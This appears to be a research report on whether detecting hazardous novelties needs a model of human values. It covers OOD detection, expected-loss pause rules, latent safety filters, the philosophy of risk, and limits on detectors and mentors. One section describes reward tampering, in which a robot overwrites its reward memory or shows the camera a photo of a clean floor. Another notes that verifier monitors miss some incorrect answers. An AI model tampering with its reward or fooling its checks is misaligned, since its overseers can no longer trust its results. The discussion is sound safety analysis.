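# Whether judging a novelty hazardous requires a model of goals and human values

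## Novelty, hazard and the three claims at issue

A robot, vehicle or software agent that works outside the laboratory will sooner or later meet something its training did not cover. Engineers want it to slow down, stop or ask for help when the unfamiliar thing is dangerous, and otherwise to keep working. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs are well developed, but picking out the dangerous ones is a separate and arguably much harder problem, because danger seems to depend on what the machine is meant to do and on what people care about. If so, a machine that reliably recognised dangerous novelties would need the description of human values that researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want) have yet to find.

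The argument mixes claims of very different strength, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Separating them requires some definitions.

### Detecting the unfamiliar

A novelty is an input or situation unlike those in the agent's training. The usual way to find one is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection: a program scores how far each input lies from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, write this out for a system that sorts inputs into k known classes. If μᵢ(x) measures how far an input x lies from the training examples of class i, the novelty score is the smallest of these distances,

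μ(x) = min{μ₁(x), …, μₖ(x)},

and x counts as novel when μ(x) ≥ γ, where γ is the threshold. A household robot that has learned cats and shoes will score a tortoise as far from both, so even the smaller distance is large and the alarm goes off. Novelty in this sense is relative to the agent, since a second robot with tortoises in its training data would raise no alarm. It can also lie in the context alone: Liu and colleagues give the case of a deer, a perfectly familiar animal, in a crowded city street.

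The formula does not refer to consequences. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review for safety engineers, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) recommend that developers set a detector a numerical target, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate. A false positive here is a familiar input that the detector flags as unfamiliar. Treating a harmless novelty as a danger is a different mistake, and a detector that met its target could still make it repeatedly.

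The household robot can encounter all four combinations of novelty and hazard. A Christmas tree in the living room is novel and harmless. A visitor lays a sleeping baby on the rug that the robot is about to vacuum, which is novel and hazardous. The laundry basket in the hall is familiar and harmless. A pan of hot oil with its handle sticking out over the edge of the stove is hazardous but familiar, because it has appeared hundreds of times in the robot's training images. An OOD detector flags the tree and the baby but not the basket or the pan, so as a detector of danger it gives a false alarm for the tree and misses the pan.

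Road vehicle engineers already use this grid. Under the ISO 21448 standard, they classify driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, aiming to shrink the set that is both unknown and hazardous (*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, 2023). The standard includes no method for measuring the size of the hazardous set.

*Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models, which take in images and text together, on the same four cases. The researchers labelled 610 images as safe, anomalous, hazardous or both, and asked the models to judge hazard and anomaly separately. One small model, prompted to reason step by step, flagged 98% of the hazardous images, but only 61% of the images it flagged were hazardous. Flagging every image would have scored 50%, because the set was balanced. On a second collection of photographs, a person with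 ketchup on them was described as covered in blood. The best combination of model and prompt still got 23% of the individual labels wrong. Stronger models have appeared since, so these error rates probably overstate the present problem. Perhaps more telling, the researchers agreed less on what was anomalous than on what was hazardous, which counts against the assumption that unusualness is objective and danger is contestable. However, they defined hazard narrowly, as immediate physical harm and significant danger to property.

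Tasks can also fail under familiar conditions. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran a robot-control model in simulation and counted 43 failures in 100 attempts with unaltered images. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle raised the count to 83. Shifting the colours, also a departure from the training images, produced no failures, but this result is odd given the 43 failures with unaltered images and should not carry much weight. A failed task is also not always a hazard.

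### Hazard as expected loss

A hazard, then, needs a definition that does not mention novelty. The one used here is a situation in which carrying on as planned has a high expected loss for someone. To find the expected loss, take each possible outcome o of action a in situation s, multiply its probability by a number for how bad it is, and add up the products:

expected loss = Σ P(o | s, a) × ℓ(o).

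The probabilities P come from a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next given the agent's actions. The badness comes from a loss function ℓ, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how bad it is. More footage of falling jars improves the world model but not the loss function, although footage of people's faces when a jar falls might improve both. Official definitions of hazard tend to leave the loss function implicit in a single word, such as "harm". ISO 21448, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports it, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and an outcome is a harm only to somebody with a reason to mind it.

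What counts as "high" depends on what the agent could do instead. Suppose it can pause, to wait or to ask a person, and that pausing causes a loss c but fully averts a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability p.

| | The bad event was coming (probability p) | It was not (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | c | c |
| Carry on | L | 0 |

Pausing costs c either way. Carrying on costs pL on average. The agent should therefore pause when pL > c, which is to say when

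p > c/L.

Suppose the robot is dusting a shelf, and its world model gives a 1% probability that it will knock off an unfamiliar jar. Pausing to ask counts as a loss of 1. In this household the jar is a spare and its loss counts as 20, so the robot should ask only if the probability exceeds 1/20, or 5%. At 1%, it should keep dusting. Next door, an identical jar is the last thing a late grandmother made, and its loss counts as 1,000. The threshold there is 0.1%, so the robot should stop and ask, even though the predicted probability is still 1%.

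Weather forecasters have used this rule for decades. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning forecasting system, traces it to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Forecasters let the ratio c/L vary between users rather than settling on one correct value. *GenCast* assesses its forecasts over a range of ratios, because some users will prepare for a storm on a slight chance and others only when it is nearly certain. *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) treats the ratio as a characteristic of the user, who compares the forecast with it. The same rule applies to software. In *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the decision is whether to send a possibly faulty answer for review. At a fault probability of 0.30, review is worthwhile if it costs 0.20 of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 0.40.

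The rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated and that pausing averts the loss. Calibration means that events given a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time, a condition that *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) makes explicit. If pausing averts only a fraction r of the loss, the threshold rises to c/(rL). Pausing may even make matters worse if the robot freezes with the hot pan in its gripper.

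The same arithmetic shows roughly how useful a bare novelty alarm is. Such an alarm does not supply p for the thing at hand, so an agent can at best use s, the share of past alarms that turned out to be dangerous. It has to treat every alarm alike, pausing at all of them if s > c/L and at none otherwise. A road authority without an ice forecast is in this position, and the road-icing paper models it as either always treating the road or never doing so, whichever is cheaper. Blanket caution can be the right policy when the losses are large enough, but someone still has to supply c/L to determine that.

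### Three claims

The definitional claim is that the concept of hazard refers to what someone values. Defining hazard by expected loss includes this reference to values, because the loss function ℓ has to rank outcomes from someone's point of view.

The information claim is that a working machine must receive some value information, from its designers or from data, to detect hazards. Value information is anything that indicates which outcomes are bad, such as a reward, a label, a demonstration or a stated rule.

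According to the full-model claim, the agent itself must have a general model of human values that it could use to judge outcomes nobody considered when building it.

A smoke alarm is consistent with the definitional and information claims but not with the full-model claim. Fire in a bedroom is a hazard because people do not want to be burned, as the definitional claim requires. Engineers put value information into the alarm when they chose what it should respond to and how strongly, as the information claim requires. But the alarm works without any model of human values. Only the full-model claim would make hazard detection as hard as alignment. If nothing stronger than the information claim holds, building a hazard detector means collecting the right labels and rules, which may be expensive and may go wrong, but is a smaller task than alignment.

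The pausing rule seems to favour the modest reading, because a single decision needs one ratio and no theory of the good life. A defender of the full-model claim can fairly reply that the smoke alarm's designers knew about smoke, while a household robot faces an open-ended list of outcomes and several people who weigh them differently. In a new situation, nobody may have set a ratio for the robot to use. The dispute is about how far limited information about values applies to cases that nobody foresaw.

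It also matters whose purposes the loss function reflects. Part of any loss comes from the task's goal, which designers have usually already written down as an instruction or a reward. In the hotel that Liu and colleagues imagine, a greeting robot should ignore a stranger without luggage, who is irrelevant to its job, but alert an employee to an unknown animal. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm sweeping clutter across a table, where a region that is off limits in one job is where the clutter should go in a later one. Danger varies with the task in these examples, but the robot doesn't need to understand human values at large, because the task description is enough to settle these cases.

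The rest of the loss falls on things outside the task, such as the cat asleep under the sofa or the neighbour below who hears every bump. A robot that judged loss only by its task would count a badly folded towel but not a scratched heirloom. If hazard is value-laden in the demanding sense, meaning that nobody can apply the category reliably without knowing what people care about, that is because people care about things beyond the task.

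### Where the value information enters

Much of the recent experimental work on this question uses robots with world models, which are learned models of their surroundings. A world model learns from recorded observations and actions to predict what comes next, so a robot can, for example, simulate a push before making it. The model makes its predictions on a latent, a compressed internal description of the situation, typically a few dozen or a few hundred numbers. Compression discards detail, and no later calculation on the latent can recover it.

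The failure set consists of the states that designers or users have marked as unacceptable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) labels each recorded moment by whether a failure is visible, such as a toppled tower of blocks, and trains a classifier to extend the labels to new latents. A latent safety filter checks a planned action in latent space and replaces it if it would lead to failure. The version that later papers build on, from *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), estimates how close the robot would come to failure even if it did its best to stay safe from then on.

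This design keeps the two factors of expected loss nearly separate. The world model makes the predictions, and the failure set contains the value information. Agrawal and colleagues use this separation by letting a user give the robot a picture of what to avoid, which changes the failure set but not the world model. The separation was not quite complete, because similarity in the raw latent did not match what a person would call similar to the pictured failure, and they had to train an extra component, with supervision, to align the two.

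Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, examined where the labels should go in. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball through a maze to a goal. A block in the way appears only in the camera image. An action is a hazard if the ball touches the block or a wall. They trained three filters on the same safety labels and set each to let through about 2% of hazards overall. They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and a hazard in the other.

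| Where the safety labels enter | Scene pairs told apart | Block hazards let through | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on top of a finished world model | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| The training of the world model itself | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| A separate encoder, trained on the labels alone | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The world model trained only for prediction had dropped the block from its latent representation, so the classifier on top could not detect the block even though it was in the pictures. The classifier reached its 2% by refusing many harmless pushes. Mootz and colleagues tested one maze and one world model, and a different prediction objective might have kept the block. The experiment still strengthens the information claim, since value information may have to shape what a system perceives as well as how it judges what it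 has perceived. It does not support the full-model claim, because labels recording whether a ball had touched something were enough.

Contact is a crude signal, and the question is how well such signals would work in a kitchen or on a company's servers. They are value-light proxies, measurable stand-ins for hazard that need far less information about values than a full account of human values would contain. Candidates include irreversibility together with the loss of future options, unfamiliarity itself, failure at the task, and physical damage to the agent or its surroundings. Seo and colleagues use a form of unfamiliarity when they add to the failure set any imagined future about which their world model is too uncertain. A proxy can raise a false alarm, such as treating the Christmas tree as a hazard, or miss a hazard, such as treating the baby on the rug as harmless. The ratio c/L determines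 how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss.

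## The conceptual argument that danger depends on what someone values

The usual case for the full-model claim involves no experiments. It starts from what words such as "danger" and "harm" mean and ends with a requirement on what a machine must contain:

1. A situation is a hazard only if carrying on could lead to an outcome that is bad for someone.
2. Predicting outcomes, however accurately, does not determine which of them are bad.
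3. The boundary between bad outcomes and harmless ones is complicated, even for a system that already describes the world well.
4. Examples of such a category do not settle how it applies to cases unlike any of them.
5. So a system that must recognise hazards among novelties needs a general model of human values.

The first four steps hold up to different degrees. The fifth does not follow from them, though it can easily seem to.

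### Danger to someone

Philosophers and engineers debated the first step long before anyone applied it to AI, mostly in discussions of risk. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) lists five technical meanings of the word. Four involve an unwanted event: the event itself, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. The fifth comes from decision theory, where a "decision under risk" is one made with known probabilities, as at a fair roulette table. In everyday speech, "risk" also implies that the event is unwanted. Given the same forecast, a couple planning an outdoor wedding talk about the risk of rain, while a farmer in a drought talks about the chance of it.

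The sociologist Eugene Rosa defined risk as a situation or event in which something of human value, including humans themselves, is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's definition, as reproduced by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, uses nearly the same words and adds that values are diverse. Rosa (1998), in *Metatheoretical foundations for post-normal risk*, starts from realism, the view that the world is as it is whatever people believe. *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain* (Aven and Renn, 2009) points out that risk in this sense does not depend on what anyone knows or perceives. For example, a gas leak endangers a sleeping family even if they cannot smell it, but only because their lives matter to someone, even if only to themselves.

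A narrower definition ties risk to goals. *On how to conceptualise and describe risk* quotes a 2009 proposal from the International Organization for Standardization, "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", and asks whether risk would disappear wherever nobody had defined objectives. This objection is a practical one for robots, because a household robot between jobs has no objective, yet the bookcase it is leaning on could still fall on a child.

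Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives "courageous" and "betray" as examples, and contrasts them with thin concepts such as "good" and purely descriptive ones such as "red". *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009), a doctoral thesis about risk and safety, rejects the traditional view that a thick concept is a factual description with an evaluation added. According to a project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, no set of purely descriptive concepts can replace the concepts of risk and safety.

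Working out how much risk there is requires value judgments, so engineers can't give a robot the descriptive half of risk and leave out the evaluation. They could do that with body mass index, which is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. People usually regard a value above 25 as bad for health, but someone with no idea why anyone minded could still compute it correctly for every patient. By contrast, whether cable barriers make a road safer depends on whether the distribution of harm counts as well as the total. The barriers save many drivers but can be very dangerous to motorcyclists who hit them, so total expected harm may fall while one group's share rises. Calculating the total also requires someone to decide how many broken legs are as bad as a death.

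This makes a good case for the first step but a weaker one for the conclusion. Even if no descriptive test matches the concept exactly, one may come close enough for a detector to do its job.

### The case for danger as a physical fact

Objectivists about risk build on facts that don't depend on anyone's opinions, such as whether a rotten bridge will hold a lorry. In the standard model of professional risk analysis, as Hansson describes it, analysts take probabilities to be frequencies or physical tendencies and multiply them by an objective quantity of harm, commonly the number of deaths.

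The strongest version of the position accepts that people count deaths because they mind dying, but it treats that choice as settled before measurement begins, so that anyone, including a machine, can then do the counting. Using expected deaths also has a practical basis, because the average outcome over many similar and independent cases approaches the expected value. A health service that always picks the option with the fewest expected deaths will therefore lose the fewest patients in the long run. If the need for judgement were enough to make risk subjective, physics would be subjective too, since scientists weigh simplicity and generality when they choose between theories.

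The position is weaker when a choice comes up only once. Suppose a country has to pick one of two medicines:

| Medicine | Possible outcomes | Expected deaths | Most deaths possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 deaths with probability 0.00001, otherwise none | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| B | 30 deaths with probability 0.5, otherwise none | 15 | 30 |

Counting expected deaths makes A the less risky choice. Many people would reasonably call B safer, and no further measurement would settle the disagreement. Hansson (2005) argues more generally that weighing harms by their probability is itself controversial on value grounds. The definition of hazard by expected loss can accommodate a preference for B, but only by putting the value judgement into the loss function ℓ, which measures how bad each outcome is. If each death in a disaster of that size counts double, for example, A's expected loss becomes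 20, against 15 for B.

Values can also affect the probabilities, so the division between a factual P and an evaluative ℓ is useful but not perfectly clean. Hansson imagines checking a revolver carefully and finding it empty. He would say he knew it was unloaded, but no longer if someone pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger. How small a doubt must be before one may treat it as zero depends on the stakes. Designers who leave rare events out of a world model to save computation are making this kind of decision, perhaps without noticing.

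Some writers treat danger as physical and risk as social. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed". If that were right, the first step of the argument would fail for danger itself. But the reason for drawing the line there is unclear, since a cliff is dangerous only if there is someone who could fall off it. There can also be plain facts about things with a social origin. Money exists only through social arrangements, but it is still a fact that someone paid $2,000 for a car. The paper is more persuasive when it argues that whoever defines risk controls which solution looks best. For example, the relative riskiness of six competing energy technologies depends on which definition the analyst adopts.

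Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, rejects both the purely objective and the purely subjective view of risk and concludes that risk involves both facts and values. *Philosophical issues related to risks and values* derives this combination from the standard notion of risk alone. Fischhoff and Kadvany (2011), in *Defining risk*, conclude that how people measure risk depends on what they value. Hermansson (2012), in *Defending the Conception of “Objective Risk”*, accepts that value judgements are involved but argues for keeping objectivity as an ideal.

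The objectivist can accept all of this and still maintain that, once people have fixed a scale of harm, whether a situation is hazardous on that scale is a factual matter. A machine could find the answer without knowing why anyone chose the scale.

### What prediction leaves open

Suppose a system has to cure a patient's cancer without important side effects. One candidate drug raises thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, which probably does not matter. Another raises serotonin by 5% and noticeably changes the patient's emotional state, which matters a good deal. An excellent model of human biology would predict both changes and all their consequences, but to judge that only the second is important, the system would also need to know that people care about their moods.

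In the expected-loss formula, a variable is important if changing it changes ℓ, and P does not determine ℓ. Switching from a loss function that counts mood to one that ignores it reverses the verdict on the second drug but leaves every prediction the same. The point goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who observed that statements about what is do not by themselves imply conclusions about what ought to be.

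Whether something is a "poison" also depends on what someone values. Biologists can establish what vodka does to a body at any dose, but people who agree on all of those effects may still disagree about whether vodka is a poison, because the word means roughly a substance whose effects are bad for whoever takes it. A chess program has a sort of common sense about when not to fight for the centre of the board. A system that studied enough biology would likewise develop common sense about what each substance does, but this would not include any reluctance to administer it. Most people experience the knowledge and the reluctance as the same common sense, so they may expect a machine that gains one to gain the other.

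Even a system with a good model of the world would need some information about values, though perhaps not much. One can reasonably object to the second step that what people mind is a fact about them, so a good enough model would already include it. But that model would also include what burglars want and what mosquitoes seek out, so the system would still need information about whose preferences count, and for what.

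The third step concerns complexity, or how much information a system would need to learn a category. A category's complexity is the length of the shortest description that picks it out in the system's vocabulary. According to the argument, a system that already had compact terms for "thyroid" and "serotonin" would still need a very long message to learn the exact boundary of "bad side effect". There are unlimited possible loss functions, each depending on different variables, and human values are one intricate example. People underestimate the length of the message because their minds already contain the machinery for making these judgments. "Just avoid the bad side effects" feels like a short instruction to them, as a single command does to a programmer who cannot see the thousands of lines of code it runs.

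The cancer drugs do not really demonstrate this. The short sentence "patients care how they feel", combined with a good model of biology, is enough to classify both drugs correctly. Description length also depends on the vocabulary. A model that predicts people well would have terms for what they complain about and what they pay to avoid, so "avoid what this patient would object to" might be a brief and useful instruction. Whether language models have already learned enough about people for this to work is an empirical question. The instruction would also fail in some cases, because patients object to injections they need and cannot object to harms nobody tells them about. Correcting each fault makes the message longer. The third step is therefore plausible if the message must specify the exact boundary, but the examples don't show how long a message would need to be to approximate it well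 enough.

### Cases the examples did not cover

The fourth step bears most directly on novelty. Suppose programmers want a system never to harm a person, so they train it on many labeled examples of people and of other things. None of the examples is a cryonically suspended brain, which is frozen in the hope that later medicine can revive its owner. On many natural measures, such a brain is more like a rock than a living person because it is cold, silent and still. The simplest rule that fits the training labels will probably class it as a non-person, perhaps with great confidence.

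Someone trying not to harm sapient life would presume the brain to be a person until proven otherwise. That presumption draws on considerations that did not affect the label of any training example, such as whether a mind that might return has a claim to protection. Even if the programmers had labelled every example correctly and the system had learned every label, it would still classify the brain with the rocks.

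This is a strong example, but it combines two difficulties that a simpler one separates. Suppose a simulated lunar lander trains only on landing pads that are painted red and ringed with flags, and later meets a red crater with no flags. "Land on red" and "land between flags" fit the training equally well, but people prefer the second because it is closer to what they think a landing pad is. Both rules are short, so the problem is not complexity but that the training examples don't show which rule to apply to the crater. One more example, a red crater labelled as a place not to land, would show this, so the lander was missing only a very small amount of value information.

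Designers can also supply value information as a written rule instead of through examples. Suppose the lander's designers write a rule that gives a score of −10 whenever a blue pixel appears beneath the lander, because astronauts wear blue suits. If no training scene contains anything blue, a network that learns only from the scores it receives in training will never learn the rule. But another design could predict the camera image that would follow from each possible action, run the written rule on the prediction, and shut down if the score is negative. That system would avoid landing on the first astronaut it encountered, even though it has no model of what an astronaut is or why people would object to landing on one.

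This method has fairly clear limits. The astronaut was new to the system, but the designers had already written a rule about astronauts. Nobody had written one for the frozen brain. Even so, an agent could be careful with the brain without classifying it correctly. A frozen brain is unlike the training data, so an OOD detector might flag it even while the classifier confidently labeled it a non-person. An agent that stopped to ask would then spare the brain without needing a view on personhood. Whether that policy is workable depends on how many strange but harmless things the agent would also have to ask about.

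### A broader category that may be simpler

Designers who accept that the exact category is complicated could look for a larger category that contains every bad outcome along with many harmless ones. It may have a much shorter description, just as specifying a library of every possible book takes less information than specifying a library that contains one particular book. In the cancer case, a rule to report every change in blood chemistry above 1% would catch the changes in both serotonin and thyroid hormone without mentioning moods. A doctor could then decide which change mattered.

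Under the c/L rule, the extra false alarms are worth accepting for a cancer drug that thousands of people will take, because the doctor's time they take up matters much less than an overlooked harm. They might not be worth accepting for a robot tidying a house, since nearly everything the robot does changes something. Kicking over a bucket of water, for example, is physically irreversible but usually trivial.

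A broad category also has to be defined, and the obvious definitions fail. "Any effect on anything" is too broad, because every movement has some minute gravitational influence on everything else. Every action would count as having effects everywhere, so the rule could not favour one over another. Measuring the size of effects helps, but some of the largest effects are ones people asked for. A cure for cancer, for example, lowers the death rate, and a system told to keep its overall effect on the world small might try to raise the death rate back to where it was.

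Designers can deal with this by listing the effects they permit, such as patients feeling healthier and more people being alive, and telling the system to minimise the rest. The list contains value information, but it may be much shorter than a list of everything that could go wrong. It can still permit too much. If someone asks for every car to be painted pink and permits all the further consequences of the paint, that covers owners noticing their pink cars, but it also covers a paint made of self-copying machines consuming the neighbourhood. Distinguishing the two seems to require judging which consequences are acceptable, unless some neutral measure can distinguish them.

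A more basic difficulty is knowing that the broad category contains everything bad. This is certain if the category is "everything", but anyone who narrows it to a usable size has to judge what can safely be left out. The blood test, for example, would not report a dangerous change of 0.5%. Judging what to leave out requires some understanding of what people care about, but the designers can supply it in advance. The broad-category reply therefore still requires information about values, but it requires less and moves much of it from the agent to its designers.

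### From the concept to the machine

People can too quickly conclude that a behaviour requires values because their first description of it mentions them. Most people asked for a machine that does no serious damage would start by listing the bad things it must not do, and the list would soon draw on everything they care about. But a machine that only ever does small things might meet the same need, and its builders would not have to finish the list.

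Wireheading is when an agent tampers with its own reward, and this style of reasoning leads to the wrong conclusion about at least the simplest form of it. Suppose a cleaning robot receives a number for each clean floor and discovers that it can write any number into its own memory. Even if this is bad only because people want clean floors rather than large numbers, the robot can avoid it without understanding what people want. Designers can have the robot score each predicted future with its current reward function instead of with the number it would receive later. A future with a huge number in memory and a dirty floor then scores badly. The same design works whatever the reward function is, so it requires no theory of human values.

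This success is limited, because if the reward function judges floors from camera images, the robot could still hold a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera. The comparison also does not prove that a similar redesign exists for hazard detection. But it does show that we cannot reliably infer a value-laden mechanism from a value-laden description, so anyone who makes that inference needs a further argument.

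Redesigning a system may not remove the need for some value judgments. The trainer of a self-driving car might decide that a crash is tragic but acceptable, while deliberately covering one up is unacceptable. No measure of physical damage would rank the cover-up as worse, because a cover-up may cause no physical damage. The system therefore needs another source for this ranking, but the trainer can state it in one sentence, and the system can follow it without a model of everything else that people value.

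The smoke alarm doesn't need a model of human values because smoke in ordinary houses is a fairly reliable sign of a fire that somebody would want to know about. It still goes off when toast burns, and it does not detect carbon monoxide, which produces no smoke. Defenders of the full-model claim can answer that a proxy that tracks harm in familiar surroundings may stop tracking it in unfamiliar ones, and that an agent with only the proxy could not notice. This is their best argument, but it depends on how often and how badly proxies fail in new situations, which we cannot determine from the meaning of "hazard."

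By itself, the conceptual argument establishes the definitional claim. It also strongly supports the information claim, because the same predictions are compatible with loss functions that call for opposite actions, and something has to select between them. Some outcomes may still be bad on nearly every loss function anyone would hold, in which case very little information might be enough to settle many cases. The argument does not establish the full-model claim, which would require showing that no practical combination of rules, labels, broad categories and questions to people is accurate enough in new situations.

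## Formal results on telling hazards apart without value information

Even a robot that predicts the results of its actions perfectly and keeps a complete record of the losses it has caused is not guaranteed to identify dangerous novelties without further information about what people want. The short proof of this is original to this report, though several published results have the same form.

### Two loss functions that differ on one outcome

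Two loss functions, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, can agree on every outcome in the agent's training but differ on one outcome, o*, that never occurred there. Suppose o* is harmless under ℓ₁, so ℓ₁(o*) = 0, but bad enough under ℓ₂ to justify a pause, so ℓ₂(o*) = L, where L is greater than the loss c from pausing. The agent now meets a situation in which continuing will certainly lead to o*.

A detector receives the agent's observations, the true dynamics of the world and the record of past losses. These inputs are the same whether ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ is the correct loss function, so the detector raises the alarm with the same probability, q, either way. If ℓ₁ is correct, every alarm is false, so the false-alarm rate is q. If ℓ₂ is correct, the detector misses a hazard whenever it does not raise the alarm, so the miss rate is 1 − q. The two rates add to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. By this measure, the detector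 does no better than a coin toss, and more data of the same kind would not help.

Suppose a robot clearing a table finds a dried bouquet. The robot has caused losses before by breaking glasses and soaking a carpet, and it correctly predicts that the bouquet will go out with the rubbish on Tuesday. In one household nobody wants the bouquet, while in another it is from the couple's wedding. If the robot's observations and history are the same in both homes, it must treat the two bouquets alike.

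Designers can still limit the agent's regret, which is the loss it incurs beyond the least it could have incurred. Pausing under ℓ₁ causes a regret of c, and carrying on under ℓ₂ causes a regret of L − c. The worst-case expected regret is smallest when the agent pauses with probability 1 − c/L, and the expected regret is then c(1 − c/L) under either loss function. With c = 1 and L = 20, the agent should pause 95% of the time. But somebody who knows what the outcome would mean to people has to supply c/L, the ratio from the pausing rule.

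A system can also stop at every novelty. If stopping is itself safe, this avoids every miss, but it causes a false alarm for every harmless novelty.

A prior, meaning an assumption about how likely each loss function is before any evidence, can do well on average. If 2% of households would mind losing an object like the bouquet and c/L is 5%, the robot should throw it away, which is the right policy across many homes but the wrong one for the married couple. But the prior has to favour some loss functions over others. The no-free-lunch theorem states that all classifiers have the same error when averaged over every possible distribution. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that each distribution on which a classifier does well has an inverse on which it does badly. If the prior treated all ways of assigning losses to new outcomes as equally likely, the robot would judge every novelty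 the same way. A useful prior has to include facts about what people tend to mind, which are value information.

The proof also stops applying if the observations differ between the two homes. A wedding photograph on the wall showing the same bouquet would be evidence for ℓ₂. The proof therefore supports the information claim, but only in the nearly tautological sense that a detector cannot tell which outcomes are bad without anything to indicate it. It does not support the full-model claim, because a single instruction to keep dried flowers would have settled the case.

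### Does the proof show too much?

A sceptic can object that the same construction would also rule out prediction, since two worlds could agree on everything in training and differ in the next situation. Yet robots often predict new situations well enough. Even novelty detection requires assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider a learner that receives examples of familiar inputs only and must later separate them from unfamiliar ones. They prove that the learner can fail however many examples it receives, even if the two kinds of input never overlap. It can succeed if a gap of some minimum width always separates them.

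This is a good reason not to treat the two-loss proof as revealing a problem unique to values. Every detector depends on assumptions that its data cannot justify. But Garov and Chaudhuri need an assumption about the geometry of the inputs, while a hazard detector needs one about what people mind. The two also differ in how an agent would discover a mistake. A robot that wrongly predicts that a jar will bounce finds out when the jar breaks, but it finds out that the jar mattered only if somebody reacts.

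Similar proofs apply to systems that already receive some feedback about right and wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) concerns language models that learn from an automatic checker, which sometimes accepts an incorrect answer. Swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect" among the accepted answers does not change the training records. A deterministic monitor that uses only those records will therefore judge any given accepted answer the same way under both labellings, and will be wrong under one of them. This holds even if the monitor's designers know that some accepted answers are incorrect.

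### What a mentor adds

The two-loss proof assumes that the agent cannot ask anyone for help. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem, "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which without trying one. Researchers avoid the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, giving the agent prior knowledge, or letting it ask for help. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) likewise holds that an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own in fully general environments. Its design needs a mentor who knows a safe action, but the mentor need not be able to recognise every catastrophic one.

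Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when a limited amount of help is enough to avoid catastrophe. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities, which the agent never observes. At any step, the agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. The model assumes that an action the mentor would take for one input is almost as safe for a similar input.

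Even with that assumption, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. Each wrong action carries a small risk, and these risks accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 sections and a million steps. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess the safe action in the rest. If half its guesses are wrong and each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, it takes that risk about 450,000 times. Its chance of surviving is below 1 in 50,000, while the mentor would certainly have survived.

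The result changes if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a family that standard learning methods can learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm that follows its best estimate of the mentor's policy and asks the mentor when an input is far from those it has already asked about. As the number of steps T grows, both the share of steps on which it asks and its shortfall in safety relative to the mentor approach zero, though they may do so slowly. The bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions in the input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million steps is 100,000 questions with one dimension, about 720,000 with ten, and nearly a million with an uncompressed camera image, which has thousands. These are upper limits, so an agent might need far fewer. The 2025 paper extends the approach to agents that must also earn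 reward in a world where some actions cannot be undone.

The mentor in these results supplies only actions, without reasons or a loss function. This counts against the full-model claim, at least wherever the similarity assumption holds. But the assumption could fail badly for the frozen brain, which resembles a rock on many natural measures, because an action that is safe for the rock might destroy the brain. The agent needs a distance measure under which nearby inputs call for similar care, and choosing that measure may require value information.

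### Novelties that do not matter

A novelty can also be harmless because the agent's existing policy copes with it. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, use separate functions for how unfamiliar something is and how much it matters. A dissimilarity function compares the present state of the world with every earlier state, and the present one is novel if even the closest match differs by more than a threshold. The function depends on the task, so two physically different states can have a dissimilarity of zero if the difference is irrelevant to the job. A regret function then compares the agent's action a with the best available action a* in the same state w:

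regret = ℓ(w, a) − ℓ(w, a*).

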